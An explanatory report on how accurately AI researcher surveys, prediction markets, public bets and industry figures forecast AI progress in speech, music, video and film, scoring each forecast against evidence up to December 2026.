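Four surveys have asked AI researchers when AI would manage particular tasks, including seven that involve speech, video or music. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first, which ran in May and June 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported the second, which ran mainly in autumn 2019. The research group AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 answers, and a journal version with the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) covered the 2022 and 2023 answers.

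| Survey | Responses | Response rate | People invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Authors at two leading machine-learning conferences |
| 2019 | 524, of which 296 were usable for forecasts | 20% | Authors at the same two conferences |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | Authors at the same two conferences |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Authors at five conferences and in one journal |

Each respondent saw only a few of the tasks. In 2016, between 31 and 43 people gave dates for each of the seven media tasks, compared with about 250 people per task in 2023.

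### How three answers become one date

Each respondent in the surveys gave three points on a curve showing probability over time. In 2023, half gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Its cumulative curve starts at zero and rises towards 100%, and two numbers, called shape and scale, determine how soon and how steeply it rises. Software picks the shape and scale that bring the curve closest to the three answers. The researchers then averaged everybody's curves:

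F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Here F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the task will be feasible within *t* years, and *n* is the number of people. The survey's 50% date is when the average probability reaches 50%. Suppose three people give probabilities of 90%, 40% and 20% that the task will be feasible within eight years. The average is 50%, so the 50% date is eight years after the survey, even though two of the three people would put their own 50% date later.

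Zhang and colleagues instead took the median shape and the median scale, partly to reduce the influence of extreme answers. Both methods assume that every task will eventually become feasible. When somebody answered "never" in 2023, the researchers recorded the answer as 100 million years.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

Respondents generally gave earlier dates when asked how many years it would take for an event to reach a given probability than when asked how probable it was by a given year. In 2023, the 50% date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 17 years away when respondents were asked for years and 34 when they were asked for probabilities. Grace (2017) reported a similar gap for the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey. The median respondent thought 28 of them were more likely than not within ten years when asked for years, but only 16 when asked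 for probabilities.

The effect varied among the media tasks. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Levermore, 2023) compares the two groups' answers on six of them. Respondents asked for years gave AI a 50% chance of producing a Top 40 song within ten years, while those asked for probabilities gave it only 27.5%. The second group was also more cautious about transcription and about learning to translate from subtitles, but more optimistic about imitating an artist's songs. The two groups agreed on reading aloud and on producing video from a new angle.

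Many of the respondents who were asked for a number of years probably chose a round one. Levermore's table puts their median 50% date at exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, including six of the seven media tasks. The exception was telephone banking, at six years. The survey's published 50% dates for media tasks, which combine both groups of respondents, range from 7.8 to 11.6 years, but much of that precision comes from the fitting and averaging. For transcription, the median respondent in each group expected success to take at least ten years, yet the published figure is 7.8. The forecast for transcription could therefore be read as either spring 2024 or mid-2026.

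### "Feasible" and "achieved and made public"

The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The 2019 survey asked when it would be achieved and made public. A lab may never attempt something it could do, or may keep a success secret, so the same beliefs should produce later dates under the 2019 wording. Yet the 2019 respondents expected AI to produce a Top 40 song sooner than the 2016 respondents had, which suggests researchers had become more optimistic. AI Impacts cautions in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable because that survey reworded so many questions.

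GPT-4 shows how the two wordings differ. OpenAI released it in March 2023, but its abilities seem to have been fully developed by February, according to a note added to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In February, those abilities would therefore count as feasible but not yet as publicly achieved.

A task counts as "feasible" up to a year before a lab completes it. If a lab starts work in June 2025 and succeeds by June 2026, the task was feasible in June 2025, so a forecast for that month remains open until June 2026. "Late" verdicts are also less certain than "early" ones, because a successful demonstration proves that a task was feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that no lab tried.

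### Seven media milestones

The table paraphrases each task but keeps all its conditions. Dates from the 2016 survey count from June of that year, and the verdicts compare the evidence with those dates. The reports on the 2023 survey show most dates only in a chart, which lists the tasks in order of date. In that chart, fine-tuning a language model, which respondents expected by 2028, comes after the first five tasks below and before the last two. Respondents expected all seven tasks within ten years.

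| Task | 50% date, 2016 survey | 50% date, 2023 survey | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech in varied accents and a noisy place as well as a typical person | Spring 2024 (7.8 years) | By 2028 | Two graders counted it as done by early 2023 | Probably early |
| Handle telephone banking as well as human operators, including many one-off requests, without annoying customers more | August 2024 (8.2 years) | By 2028 | Best voice agent completed 82.8% of simulated service tasks in December 2026 | Probably late |
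| Read a written passage aloud so that an expert listener can't tell the recording from a voice actor's | Mid-2025 (9 years) | By 2028 | Parity with people on single sentences | Undecided |
| Translate speech in a new language after learning it only from unlimited subtitled films, with ordinary training data for other languages | Mid-2026 (10 years) | By 2028 | Graded as not done in February 2023 | Undecided |
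| Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a particular artist's new song | Spring 2027 (10.8 years) | By 2028 | Graded as not done in February 2023 | Undecided |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 and output it as a complete audio file | Autumn 2027 (11.4 years) | By 2033 | Graded as not done in February 2023 | Undecided |
| Watch a short video, build a 3D model of the scene and make a realistic video of it from a very different angle | Early 2028 (11.6 years) | By 2033 | Two graders counted it as done, one of them in 2021 | Early |

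The graders were Levermore and Scott Alexander. In *Through a glass darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander (2023) dated the new-angle task to 2021 and transcription to 2022.

The verdict on the new-angle task is the safest, because any success before 2028 counts as early. However, Levermore's table shortens the task to "Generate video from a photograph", which is much easier. The original task requires the new video to match a real house or street, but a video generator working from a photograph can invent whatever the photograph doesn't show. Alexander's table keeps the original meaning.

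The verdict on transcription depends on how well a "typical human" can transcribe speech in a noisy room. The closest comparison described earlier used audiobook recordings, which Apple's system transcribed more accurately than paid online workers did, but those recordings are very different from speech in a crowded café. Without a human score on the same noisy, accented speech, the evidence supports only a verdict of "probably early".

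The forecast for telephone banking was probably too early. It was for August 2024, which allows a lab until August 2025 to build the system. In the realistic version of the τ-Voice tests, published in 2026, the best voice model completed only 38% of customer-service tasks. However, none of the tasks involved banks, and no human agents were tested for comparison. GPT-5 scored much higher by text, so a determined lab might have done better with a system built around a text model, though that system would still have had to recognize callers' names correctly.

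The subtitle task is ambiguous because the question doesn't specify what language the actors speak in the films, only that the subtitles are in the new language. If they speak English, the system gets translations but no speech in the new language. If they speak the new language, it gets plenty of speech but no translations, and has to infer the meaning from the pictures. Transcription systems that cover 1,600 languages don't show whether the task has been achieved, because they write down speech without translating it.

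The two song tasks are hard to judge. A fair imitation test needs real songs that the listeners haven't heard, and an artist's most experienced listeners will know everything the artist has released. The other task requires a song "good enough" for the Top 40, whether or not it charts. Chart position doesn't settle whether a song is good enough, because promotion and curiosity about AI can also affect it.

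### Reading aloud under four rules

The reading task requires a recording that "can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener". Forty-three respondents gave it a 50% chance of being achieved by mid-2025. Depending on how a judge interprets that standard, the forecast was about three years too late, about right, or still unresolved.

| What the judge accepts | Best evidence | Verdict |
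|---|---|---|
| Listeners rate single sentences as highly as the original speaker's | NaturalSpeech, 2022 | About three years early |
| Listeners rate single sentences in unfamiliar voices as highly as recordings | VALL-E 2, 2024 | About a year early |
| Ordinary listeners can't pick out cloned voices reading single sentences | Lavan and colleagues, 2025 | Close |
| Expert listeners can't tell a long passage from a voice actor's reading | None of the listening tests described earlier | Undecided |

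The first two rules test something different from the survey question, because people can find two voices equally good and still know which is synthetic. The third rule is closer to the question, but the verdict depends on which experiment the judge uses, since Barrington and colleagues' listeners were better than Lavan's at spotting clones from the same tool.

None of these experiments used expert listeners, and a sound engineer may notice a missing breath that most people would not. *Atari early*, an early check on the 2016 forecasts, described reading aloud as "coming along" based on the judgement of someone with a self-described "very non-expert ear". The material also matters, because "a written passage" could be two sentences or a chapter, and a voice actor reading fiction has to do more than a narrator of non-fiction.

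The size of the test can also determine the conclusion. If an expert identifies the synthetic recording in 55 of 100 pairs, luck is a reasonable explanation, since someone guessing would do at least that well about 18% of the time. For 550 correct out of 1,000, the chance of doing at least that well by guessing is about one in a thousand. The success rate is 55% in both tests, but only the larger one would show that the expert can tell the recordings apart.

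Both graders judged in 2023 that AI had not yet done this task, although NaturalSpeech had appeared the year before. They presumably wanted more than parity with human speech on single sentences. The most defensible verdict is still "undecided", because the forecast was early for a sentence or two, but the tests don't show whether it was right for a passage that would challenge an actor.

### What the first ten years produced

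Researchers in the 2016 survey gave AI at least a 50% chance of doing 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Four of the 20 are media tasks: transcription, telephone banking, reading aloud and translation learned from subtitles. AI has probably achieved transcription and probably missed telephone banking, while reading aloud and subtitle translation are undecided. Generating video of a scene from a new angle, which had the latest forecast date of the seven media tasks, seems to have been achieved first.

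If researchers gave a task a 50% chance of being feasible within nine years, its chance within ten years was only slightly better than even, so they were not predicting that all 20 tasks would be feasible by then. All seven media tasks had 50% dates within about two years of the ten-year mark, so it was reasonable to expect three or four of them to be feasible by mid-2026.

Two of the seven tasks count as done if the undecided ones are treated as not done, and six if they are all treated as done. If each task had an independent 50% chance, the probability of two or fewer successes would be 23%, and of six or more about 6%. A count of two is therefore consistent with the forecasts. A count of six would suggest that the researchers were somewhat too cautious about media, though seven tasks are too few to establish that.

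The researchers' forecasts seem to have been much less accurate in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, they gave AI a 50% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems within 27 years, without further human input. A proof made with AI settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

### Published scores and their critics

Levermore scored all 32 tasks as of February 2023 and concluded that the researchers had done "a fairly good job". By Levermore's count, they had expected about nine tasks to be done by then, and ten were. Their Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, was 0.21. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Their score would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor.

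Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31 in one random trial. This suggests that the researchers had some idea which abilities would come first. Levermore thought AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

The media forecasts look weaker by the same method. Levermore rounded probabilities down to the nearest one in the survey, so every media task counts as a 10% forecast. Two of the seven tasks had been achieved, giving an average score of (2 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.01)/7 = 0.24, barely better than always answering 50%. If transcription, a debatable case, had not counted as achieved, the score would have been 0.12 and the same forecasts would have looked excellent.

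Levermore acknowledged that the rounding was unfair to the researchers overall, but it helped them on telephone banking. The median respondent who was asked for a number of years had given that task a 50% chance within six years, and Levermore tested forecasts at five and a half. A probability of around 43% would have been closer to their view than 10%, but it would have given them a worse score because AI had not achieved the task by then.

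Levermore also counted only public achievements, although the survey had asked about feasibility. Labs may have had unreleased systems that could do more of the tasks. Levermore partly allowed for this by testing forecasts for a date one year before the assessment.

Alexander was more sceptical of surveys. The 2016 forecasts had seemed accurate, but Alexander considered the 2022 survey unreliable because respondents often misjudged tasks that AI had already done. If researchers did not know the current state of the field, their earlier success may have been partly luck.

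Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts shared some of these doubts. They saw signs that the respondents were not accurate forecasters across the range of questions. Answers differed so widely that few could be close to the truth, and small changes in the wording of questions affected the results. Grace and colleagues still considered AI researchers among the people best placed to make informed guesses, and noted that an average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate.

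### Future dates for finished tasks

Respondents in 2023 gave future dates even for tasks that AI had arguably done. For example, both graders had counted generating video from a new angle as done, but respondents expected AI to do this later than it would fine-tune a language model by itself. AI Impacts had kept all the old tasks in the survey, whether or not its researchers thought AI had already done them.

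The statistical method exaggerates this problem. Every gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so the date when the average reaches 50% would be slightly in the future even if every respondent thought the task was already done. That can't explain dates several years away. Either many respondents didn't know what AI could do outside their own specialty, or they interpreted the tasks more strictly than the graders did. The survey didn't ask whether AI had already done each task, so the answers don't show which explanation is right.

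Newer surveys also tended to give later dates, as they did for 15 of the 18 tasks charted in the original 2016 paper. The three exceptions must have been writing a bestseller, winning a student mathematics contest and proving publishable theorems, whose dates all became more than a decade earlier. So the dates for transcription, telephone banking, reading aloud and the Top 40 song all became later. The transcription date did so when, in both graders' view, AI had already succeeded at the task or was succeeding.

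ChatGPT and the first text-to-video models to attract wide attention appeared between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023. Respondents asked to answer in years estimated shorter waits in the second survey for all seven media tasks, by an average of 1.2 years for telephone banking and up to 2.7 years for transcription. But the surveys were about 1.25 years apart, so the waits would have shortened by that much even if nobody had changed their mind about the dates. The margin of error for every task includes that figure, so the answers give no clear evidence that rapid progress made researchers expect any of these abilities at an earlier date.

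## How accurate were public predictions, bets and prediction markets?

Traders on a prediction market can revise their estimates every day, whereas a survey records each person's estimate once. In early 2023 Scott Alexander, one of the two graders of the 2016 survey, opened a market on whether AI will be able to make a complete, high-quality film from a prompt by early 2028. The market is on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on user-written questions. Each YES share pays 1 unit if the answer is yes, so a price of 0.38 implies a 38% chance.

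Alexander's example prompt is for a 120-minute crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars. The film must be "more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film". It can be recognizable as AI-made as long as it is "pretty good". One confirmed laboratory demonstration would be enough, even if the public has no access to the system, and the criteria set no limit on cost.

Traders have been much more optimistic than Scott Alexander was. In *Grading My 2018 Predictions For 2023* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he gave AI a 2% chance of making films equal to big-budget ones by January 2028, and a 40% chance of making a short cartoon clip that roughly resembled the request.

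| Date | Price | Recent news |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2024 | About 30% | |
| 19 February 2024 | About 40% | OpenAI had shown Sora four days earlier |
| May 2025 | 38% | Google had just released Veo 3 |
| April 2026 | 26% | OpenAI had announced Sora's closure |
| June 2026 | 32% | |

The two figures from 2024 come from Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24*, and the last comes from the list *Markets by Scott Alexander*. None of these prices reflects the AI films that reached cinemas in autumn 2026.

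### Why the price fell while the models improved

The price is an estimate of the chance of success before a deadline, so it can fall while the technology improves. If success were equally likely in every month, a 40% chance in February 2024 would shrink to 29% by late May 2025, 20% by April 2026 and 18% by June, just because less time remained. The actual prices were higher, so by this simple model traders had come to think success more likely in each remaining month.

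However, a constant monthly chance of success is unrealistic because progress accumulates. If traders never expected success before late 2027, the passing of 2024 and 2025 gave them no reason to sell, and the fall in 2026 was a real loss of confidence. The price doesn't show whether traders' expectations were closer to this or to a constant monthly chance.

Better clips raise the price only if they are better than traders expected. The market barely moved when Veo 3 came out, and one trader on Manifold took this as evidence that the price had been accurate. Another replied that it could not support that conclusion. Traders might have foreseen a model like Veo 3, or thought that eight-second clips had little to do with a two-hour film.

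Sora's closure had a clearer effect. Several traders said they had bet against the film because of it, and one called OpenAI's decision a major negative signal. But OpenAI closed the product largely to free up computing power and kept the research team. The closure was therefore better evidence about whether a company would pay for such a film than about whether the technology could make one.

Traders also disagree about what counts as "high-quality", so they could resolve the market differently after watching the same film. In 2025, one argued on Manifold that slight morphing in the background shouldn't matter if viewers could follow the plot. Another wanted something that seemed like a real film. A third, who held a large bet on NO, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a film whose characters' haircuts changed between scenes would fall far short.

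A related market on Manifold requires only a film as good as *The Room*, a drama famous for being bad. In September 2024 its price was 68%, which one trader described as almost twice the main market's. The comparison is rough, but traders evidently thought the main market's stricter quality requirement alone cut the chance nearly in half.

The single-prompt requirement rules out the way people make AI films today. One trader on Manifold thought a program could combine many models, as long as a person could make one film with 20 seconds of prompting, or a thousand films with 20,000 seconds. That reading would allow an agent that writes a script, generates shots and edits them, but not a director who discards bad clips. People still disagreed about whether the prompt could contain a complete screenplay.

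Clip length is a smaller obstacle than these, because an agent can join short shots. In 2025 a trader argued that going from one minute to an hour would take much less time than going from one second to a minute. The longest clip the public can generate in one go has since grown only from 20 seconds to 30.

### What a 38% forecast would score

The Brier score, used in the previous section to grade the surveys, is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

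Brier score = ((f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (fₙ − oₙ)²) / n

Here *f* is the forecast probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *n* is the number of forecasts. The 38% forecast of May 2025 will score 0.38² = 0.14 if no AI can make the film by early 2028, and (0.38 − 1)² = 0.38 if one can.

Squaring the errors rewards people for giving the probability they believe. If the true chance is 38%, a forecaster who says 38% will score 0.24 on average over many such questions, while one who exaggerates and says 10% will score a worse 0.31. But the exaggerator may do better on any single question. Alexander's 2% will score 0.0004 if the answer is no and 0.96 if it is yes.

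Several public models can make a short cartoon clip from a description, so his other forecast can already be scored. His 40% scores 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50%. His forecast about films may still prove right.

A market's score depends on which day's price is used. If the answer is no, the February 2024 price will score 0.16 and the April 2026 price only 0.07, partly because the later traders had a shorter period to predict. A fair comparison between a market and an expert therefore uses forecasts from the same date.

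### How close the films of 2026 came

The experiment that most closely matches Alexander's question took place in July 2026. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* describes an attempt to have the language model Claude Fable 5 direct an adaptation of the novel *The House on the Borderland*. Claude wrote the storyboard, ran the video models and coordinated eleven other AI models. The film runs 1 hour 48 minutes, but its maker called it a failure.

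Many of the problems lay outside the video models. Claude's first storyboard was for a 49-minute film, although the instructions asked for a feature. Claude also often put too much action into an eight-second shot. After watching each cut, the person making the film wrote about 400 lines of corrections, and the models tended to fix the main types of fault and leave the rest uncorrected. That much human help would disqualify the film under the single-prompt rule even if it had been good.

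The final cut used 849 of 6,358 clips, or 13%. The Kalshi advertisement in 2025 used at most 5%, but the two makers may have had different standards. At $0.10 a second, all the footage would have cost $5,146. Shots that failed once were more likely to fail again, so a difficult scene can cost much more than the average rate suggests. The maker expects developers to fix all the main problems by the end of 2027, which is almost exactly the market's deadline.

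Films with more human work have got further. *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute fantasy, cost $500,000, mostly for computing, according to 爱范儿's *价值350万的“提示词”开源了，揭秘全球首部全AI生成的电影长片* (2026). Fifteen people made it. They generated the footage in 14 days, not counting the time spent preparing characters and settings beforehand or on editing, repairs and sound afterwards. The published project contains 115,451 files.

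Reviews have varied even between films by the same person. Prof G Media's *The 2000 Movie* praised the lighting and expressive faces in Ash Koosha's film about a crackdown in Iran. His next film, a two-and-a-half-hour version of the *Odyssey*, drew sharp criticism, according to gen-ai.news' *The 2.5-hour AI-generated Odyssey movie is 2.5 hours too long* (2026). Koosha wrote, directed and scored the film, and its hero has his likeness.

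*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film directed by Zack London, opened in Los Angeles in December 2026. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) reports that AI generated every image. But the voices and music are human, and *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026) puts the crew at about 31 people. London said a full team worked 60-hour weeks for a year. If all 31 did, the film took about 97,000 hours of work.

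It wasn't the first such film in cinemas either. *China's First Fully AI-Generated Film is Crashing and Burning* (gen-ai.news, 2026) had reported a nationwide Chinese release in October, with 10,000 screenings on opening day and weak ticket sales. Anyone betting on "the first fully AI film" would need to define "fully" in advance.

In mid-2026, FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds AI forecasting systems, judged success on Alexander's question very unlikely. It argued that a system would have to handle plot, acting, continuity, sound and editing all at once, without a person choosing among the results. Companies also have more reason to sell tools to filmmakers than to replace them. FutureSearch thought the question would most plausibly resolve YES if a large lab privately demonstrated an agent that plans a film and directs other models. Its argument against success is stronger than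 the common one about short clips, and it makes the June price of 32% look high.

### How far to trust a play-money price

Manifold traders risk their standing on the site but not their savings, so some people doubt its prices. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* responds to this doubt with data showing that the site is well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 30% happen about 30% of the time. But calibration is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show that any one price is right, especially on a question that stays open for five years.

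Questions that take years to resolve tie up traders' money, so the prices of unlikely events can stay too high. In April 2026, someone certain that the film wouldn't exist could pay 74 units for NO shares that would return 100 by early 2028, a gain of 35%. If the price of YES were 5%, the same trader would pay 95 and gain only about 5%, which is hardly worth the wait. Manifold used to reduce this problem by lending traders money against their bets. After it stopped, a trader in the low-quality film market complained that experienced users avoided five-year questions altogether.

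One trader can also move a price without any news. The film market fell steeply at the start of 2024, and Alexander wrote that he didn't know why. A reader of his blog explained that a single trader had left Manifold and sold all their shares. Part of the jump after Sora may therefore have been a recovery from that sale.

The number of traders matters too. Alexander's market had 4,463 traders by June 2026. Another Manifold market, on when a film made by AI will first be a box-office hit, showed an average forecast of 3 February 2037, a precise date based on the bets of only four people.

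The person who writes a Manifold question also decides the answer. In a post about the site's origins, Manifold's founders acknowledged that a creator could be dishonest and that traders who disagreed with a decision might have no recourse. Nobody has given a reason to doubt Alexander's honesty, but traders still have to guess what he will consider "pretty good". One trader opened a separate market on how he would decide.

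Stricter rules reduce this uncertainty. Manifold's *When will the first completely AI-made feature-length movie be released?* limits the prompt to 2,048 characters and disqualifies films if a person joined the shots or chose the best ones. The forecasting site Metaculus has a looser question, which requires only the pictures and sound to come from AI, so people could write the script and edit the film. Alexander described this question as the same as his own, but a reader pointed out the difference. A higher probability on Metaculus could therefore reflect its looser rules rather than greater optimism among its users.

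### Hao Li and the perfect fake

Hao Li, a computer scientist known for his deepfakes, revised a forecast within days, and the new one was less accurate. In September 2019 he told an MIT conference that perfect, easy-to-make fakes were about three years away, according to Futurism's *Deepfake Pioneer*. That Friday he told CNBC that "perfectly real" videos would arrive in 6 to 12 months. Business Insider reports that he had "recalibrated" because of recent developments, including the popularity of Zao, a Chinese face-swapping app.

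Li's prediction should have come true by September 2020 at the latest, and it did not. Convincing fakes of Tom Cruise became famous in early 2021, but they needed a visual effects artist and an actor who resembled Cruise, whereas Li had meant something the average person could use. Even in Runway's test of January 2026, people could tell real five-second clips from generated ones slightly more often than chance. Li was a few years early if "perfectly real" means that a short clip fools many viewers, and more than five years early if it means that nobody can tell.

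He also said that there would soon be "no way that we can actually detect" deepfakes, as quoted in HotHardware's *'Perfectly Real' Deepfake Videos Could Be Just 6 Months Away*. That is a different claim, because software may find traces that people miss.

### Sequoia's table

In September 2022 the investment firm Sequoia Capital published *Generative AI*, an essay with a chart predicting what AI would be able to do in each medium and when. For video, the chart predicted basic first drafts in 2023, second drafts in 2025, and films that were "personalized dreams" in 2030. The firm warned that "2025 and beyond is just a guess".

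The entry for 2023 was about right, since ModelScope and Runway's early models could make rough clips that year. The entry for 2025 was too cautious. Kalshi broadcast an advertisement made with Veo 3 that June, so some generated clips were already finished products rather than drafts. It is too early to judge the entry for 2030.

The essay's text was less optimistic than its chart, so a reader could later quote whichever turned out to be more accurate. The chart put personalized films in 2030, but the text listed going "from text to Pixar film", which is much the same achievement, among the developments one might imagine "multiple decades out".

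A year later, Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI’s Act Two* said the firm had been wrong to expect Hollywood-quality video and natural-sounding speech to take nearly a decade. It cited ElevenLabs' voices and Runway as evidence of faster progress. This admission was reasonable for speech but premature for video, because Runway's clips in 2023 lasted seconds and had obvious faults.

David Holz, the head of the image company Midjourney, made a more specific forecast at about the same time. According to The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI*, he thought AI could produce content in real time at 30 frames a second in as little as two years, and that consoles could generate whole game worlds in ten. Genie 3 reached 24 frames a second in August 2025, about a year after the earliest date he gave for real-time content. It also generated worlds that users could explore, though not on a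 console, seven years before the date he gave for game worlds.

### A bet that Alexander won twice

In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image models would be able to combine several details correctly within three years. The bet used five prompts, including one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. For Alexander to win, a model had to get every detail right in at least one of ten images per prompt, for at least three of the prompts.

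Alexander declared victory after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. The model would not depict people, so the pictures showed robots instead, and critics said some details were still wrong. Professional data labellers at Surge AI agreed with the critics, and Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o met the conditions before the deadline, and the bet's judge, the writer Gwern Branwen, ruled for Alexander.

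Alexander was right about the capability, but the bet didn't test reliability. A model that produces a correct image only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of getting at least one right in ten attempts, so the outcome doesn't show that a designer could expect the correct picture on the first attempt.

### Nine-tenths of everything online

A 2022 Europol report on deepfakes said experts estimated that as much as 90% of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". The figure appears to come from a 2020 book by Nina Schick, which quoted the head of Synthesia, a company that sells synthetic video. His estimate was for video alone.

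Whether the claim can be checked depends on what counts as content. If it means everything online, AI would have had to produce nine times as much as people had ever posted, which is very unlikely. If it means only new material, the answer depends on whether to count files, words or hours watched, and on whether a human article with an AI-corrected paragraph is "synthetic". The words "as much as" and "may" also make the claim hard to refute, since 20% would be compatible with both. As a prediction that AI would produce nearly everything people see online by 2026, it was wrong.

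### Three forecasts from and about Hollywood

In April 2023 Joe Russo, who co-directed several Marvel films, told an interviewer that AI could create a film in "two years". He imagined a viewer asking a streaming service for a romantic comedy starring the viewer's own likeness and Marilyn Monroe's, and getting a competent story. No such service existed in April 2025, and none of the films of 2026 comes close to Russo's description. He seems to have underestimated how much harder it is to make a whole film than a scene.

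In November 2023, DreamWorks co-founder Jeffrey Katzenberg said that a world-class animated film used to take 500 artists five years, and predicted that within three years it would take less than 10% of that. That would be a drop from 2,500 years of work to under 250.

On labor alone, Katzenberg was right by a wide margin. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* took about 31 people one year, or 47 working years if each 60-hour week counts as one and a half ordinary weeks. That is less than 2% of his old figure. But he specified a world-class film, and nobody has shown that this one is comparable to the best of DreamWorks. It may not count as animation either, since the Academy's rules exclude it from the animated Oscars for lack of human craft. The forecast expired last month, and the fairest verdict is that it has not been shown to be correct. If he meant that studios in general would work this way by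 now, he was wrong.

The research firm Gartner predicted that by 2030 a "major blockbuster film" would come out with 90% of it generated by AI. Several films already exceed that percentage for images, so the remaining question is what counts as a blockbuster. The Chinese film of October 2026 may already qualify if a wide release is enough, but it clearly doesn't if a large audience is required. Gartner's forecast looks plausible, but a judge would first have to choose whether to define a blockbuster by budget, number of screens or ticket sales.

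### Following a film from beginning to end

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a researcher known for criticizing claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, made a bet on ten AI tasks. One requires AI to watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, "know when to laugh", summarize it without inventing anything, and explain the characters' motives.

If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning (20/22) to break even. He could win even if AI fails the film task, so the result may not settle whether models understand films.

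Current models can take in a two-hour film, and they score well on questions about shorter videos. The rule against making things up is harder to meet, because it tests reliability. If a summary contains 40 statements and each has a 99% chance of being true, 67% of summaries will be free of errors. Judges will also have to decide how many films a model must get right, and whether an occasional mistake that a human viewer might make counts as failure.

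### Sorting the errors

The table gives the verdict on each prediction and the kind of mistake or difficulty that mattered most.

| Prediction | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li: perfect fakes for everyone | September 2020 | Wrong | Capability, overestimated |
| Sequoia: second-draft video | 2025 | Too cautious | Capability, underestimated |
| Alexander: image composition | June 2025 | Right | Unclear wording, which caused the false victory |
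| Russo: a film on request | April 2025 | Wrong | Length |
| Europol: 90% of online content | 2026 | Wrong on the ordinary reading | Adoption |
| Katzenberg: a tenth of the labor | November 2026 | Not shown | Unclear wording |
| Marcus and Brundage: understanding a film | End of 2027 | Open | Reliability |
| Gartner: a generated blockbuster | 2030 | Open | Unclear wording |

The clearest failures in the table were too optimistic, but for different reasons. Li misjudged how soon a technique would mature. Russo extended progress on short clips to a complete story, and the Europol figure relied on what AI could produce as a guide to what people would publish. Sequoia was too pessimistic about short video. The same person could therefore have underestimated the clips of 2025 and overestimated the films of 2026 without contradicting themselves.

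Tianwei Yin, who co-developed the video software CausVid, told Scientific American that systems would efficiently generate five minutes of video by the following year and an hour not long after. Genie 3 had already run for several minutes, though ordinary video models still stop at 30 seconds. An hour of continuous video would not make Russo's prediction correct, because it might not tell a story.

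### Why these predictions are a biased sample

Reporters tend to quote people who expect perfect fakes in six months, and seldom quote those who expect steady progress and a lot of editing. Suppose 100 experts guess when an event will happen, their guesses are right on average, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. The five earliest guesses will be about six years too early on average. If only those five are widely reported, the experts will look recklessly optimistic, even though the group was right on average.

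Breakthroughs produce the opposite bias, because people then search for old statements that they were impossible or far away. Yann LeCun's remark that good video generation was unsolved is remembered largely because OpenAI showed Sora a few days later.

Many well-known forecasters also have a financial interest in AI. Sequoia invests in AI companies, Synthesia sells synthetic video, and Katzenberg later co-founded a video start-up. This interest may give them better information, but it also gives them a reason to publish their more exciting expectations.

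The eight predictions in the table are also well known, so the share that came true is not an estimate of how often experts are right. Surveys avoid this problem by counting every respondent's answers, and a forecaster can avoid it by publishing a full list in advance and grading every item. Alexander did this with his 2018 predictions. His list included a passing suggestion that AI might generate images and stories from a prompt, which he was proud of, and a 1% chance that the US Supreme Court would substantially overturn *Roe v. Wade* by 2023, which it did in 2022.
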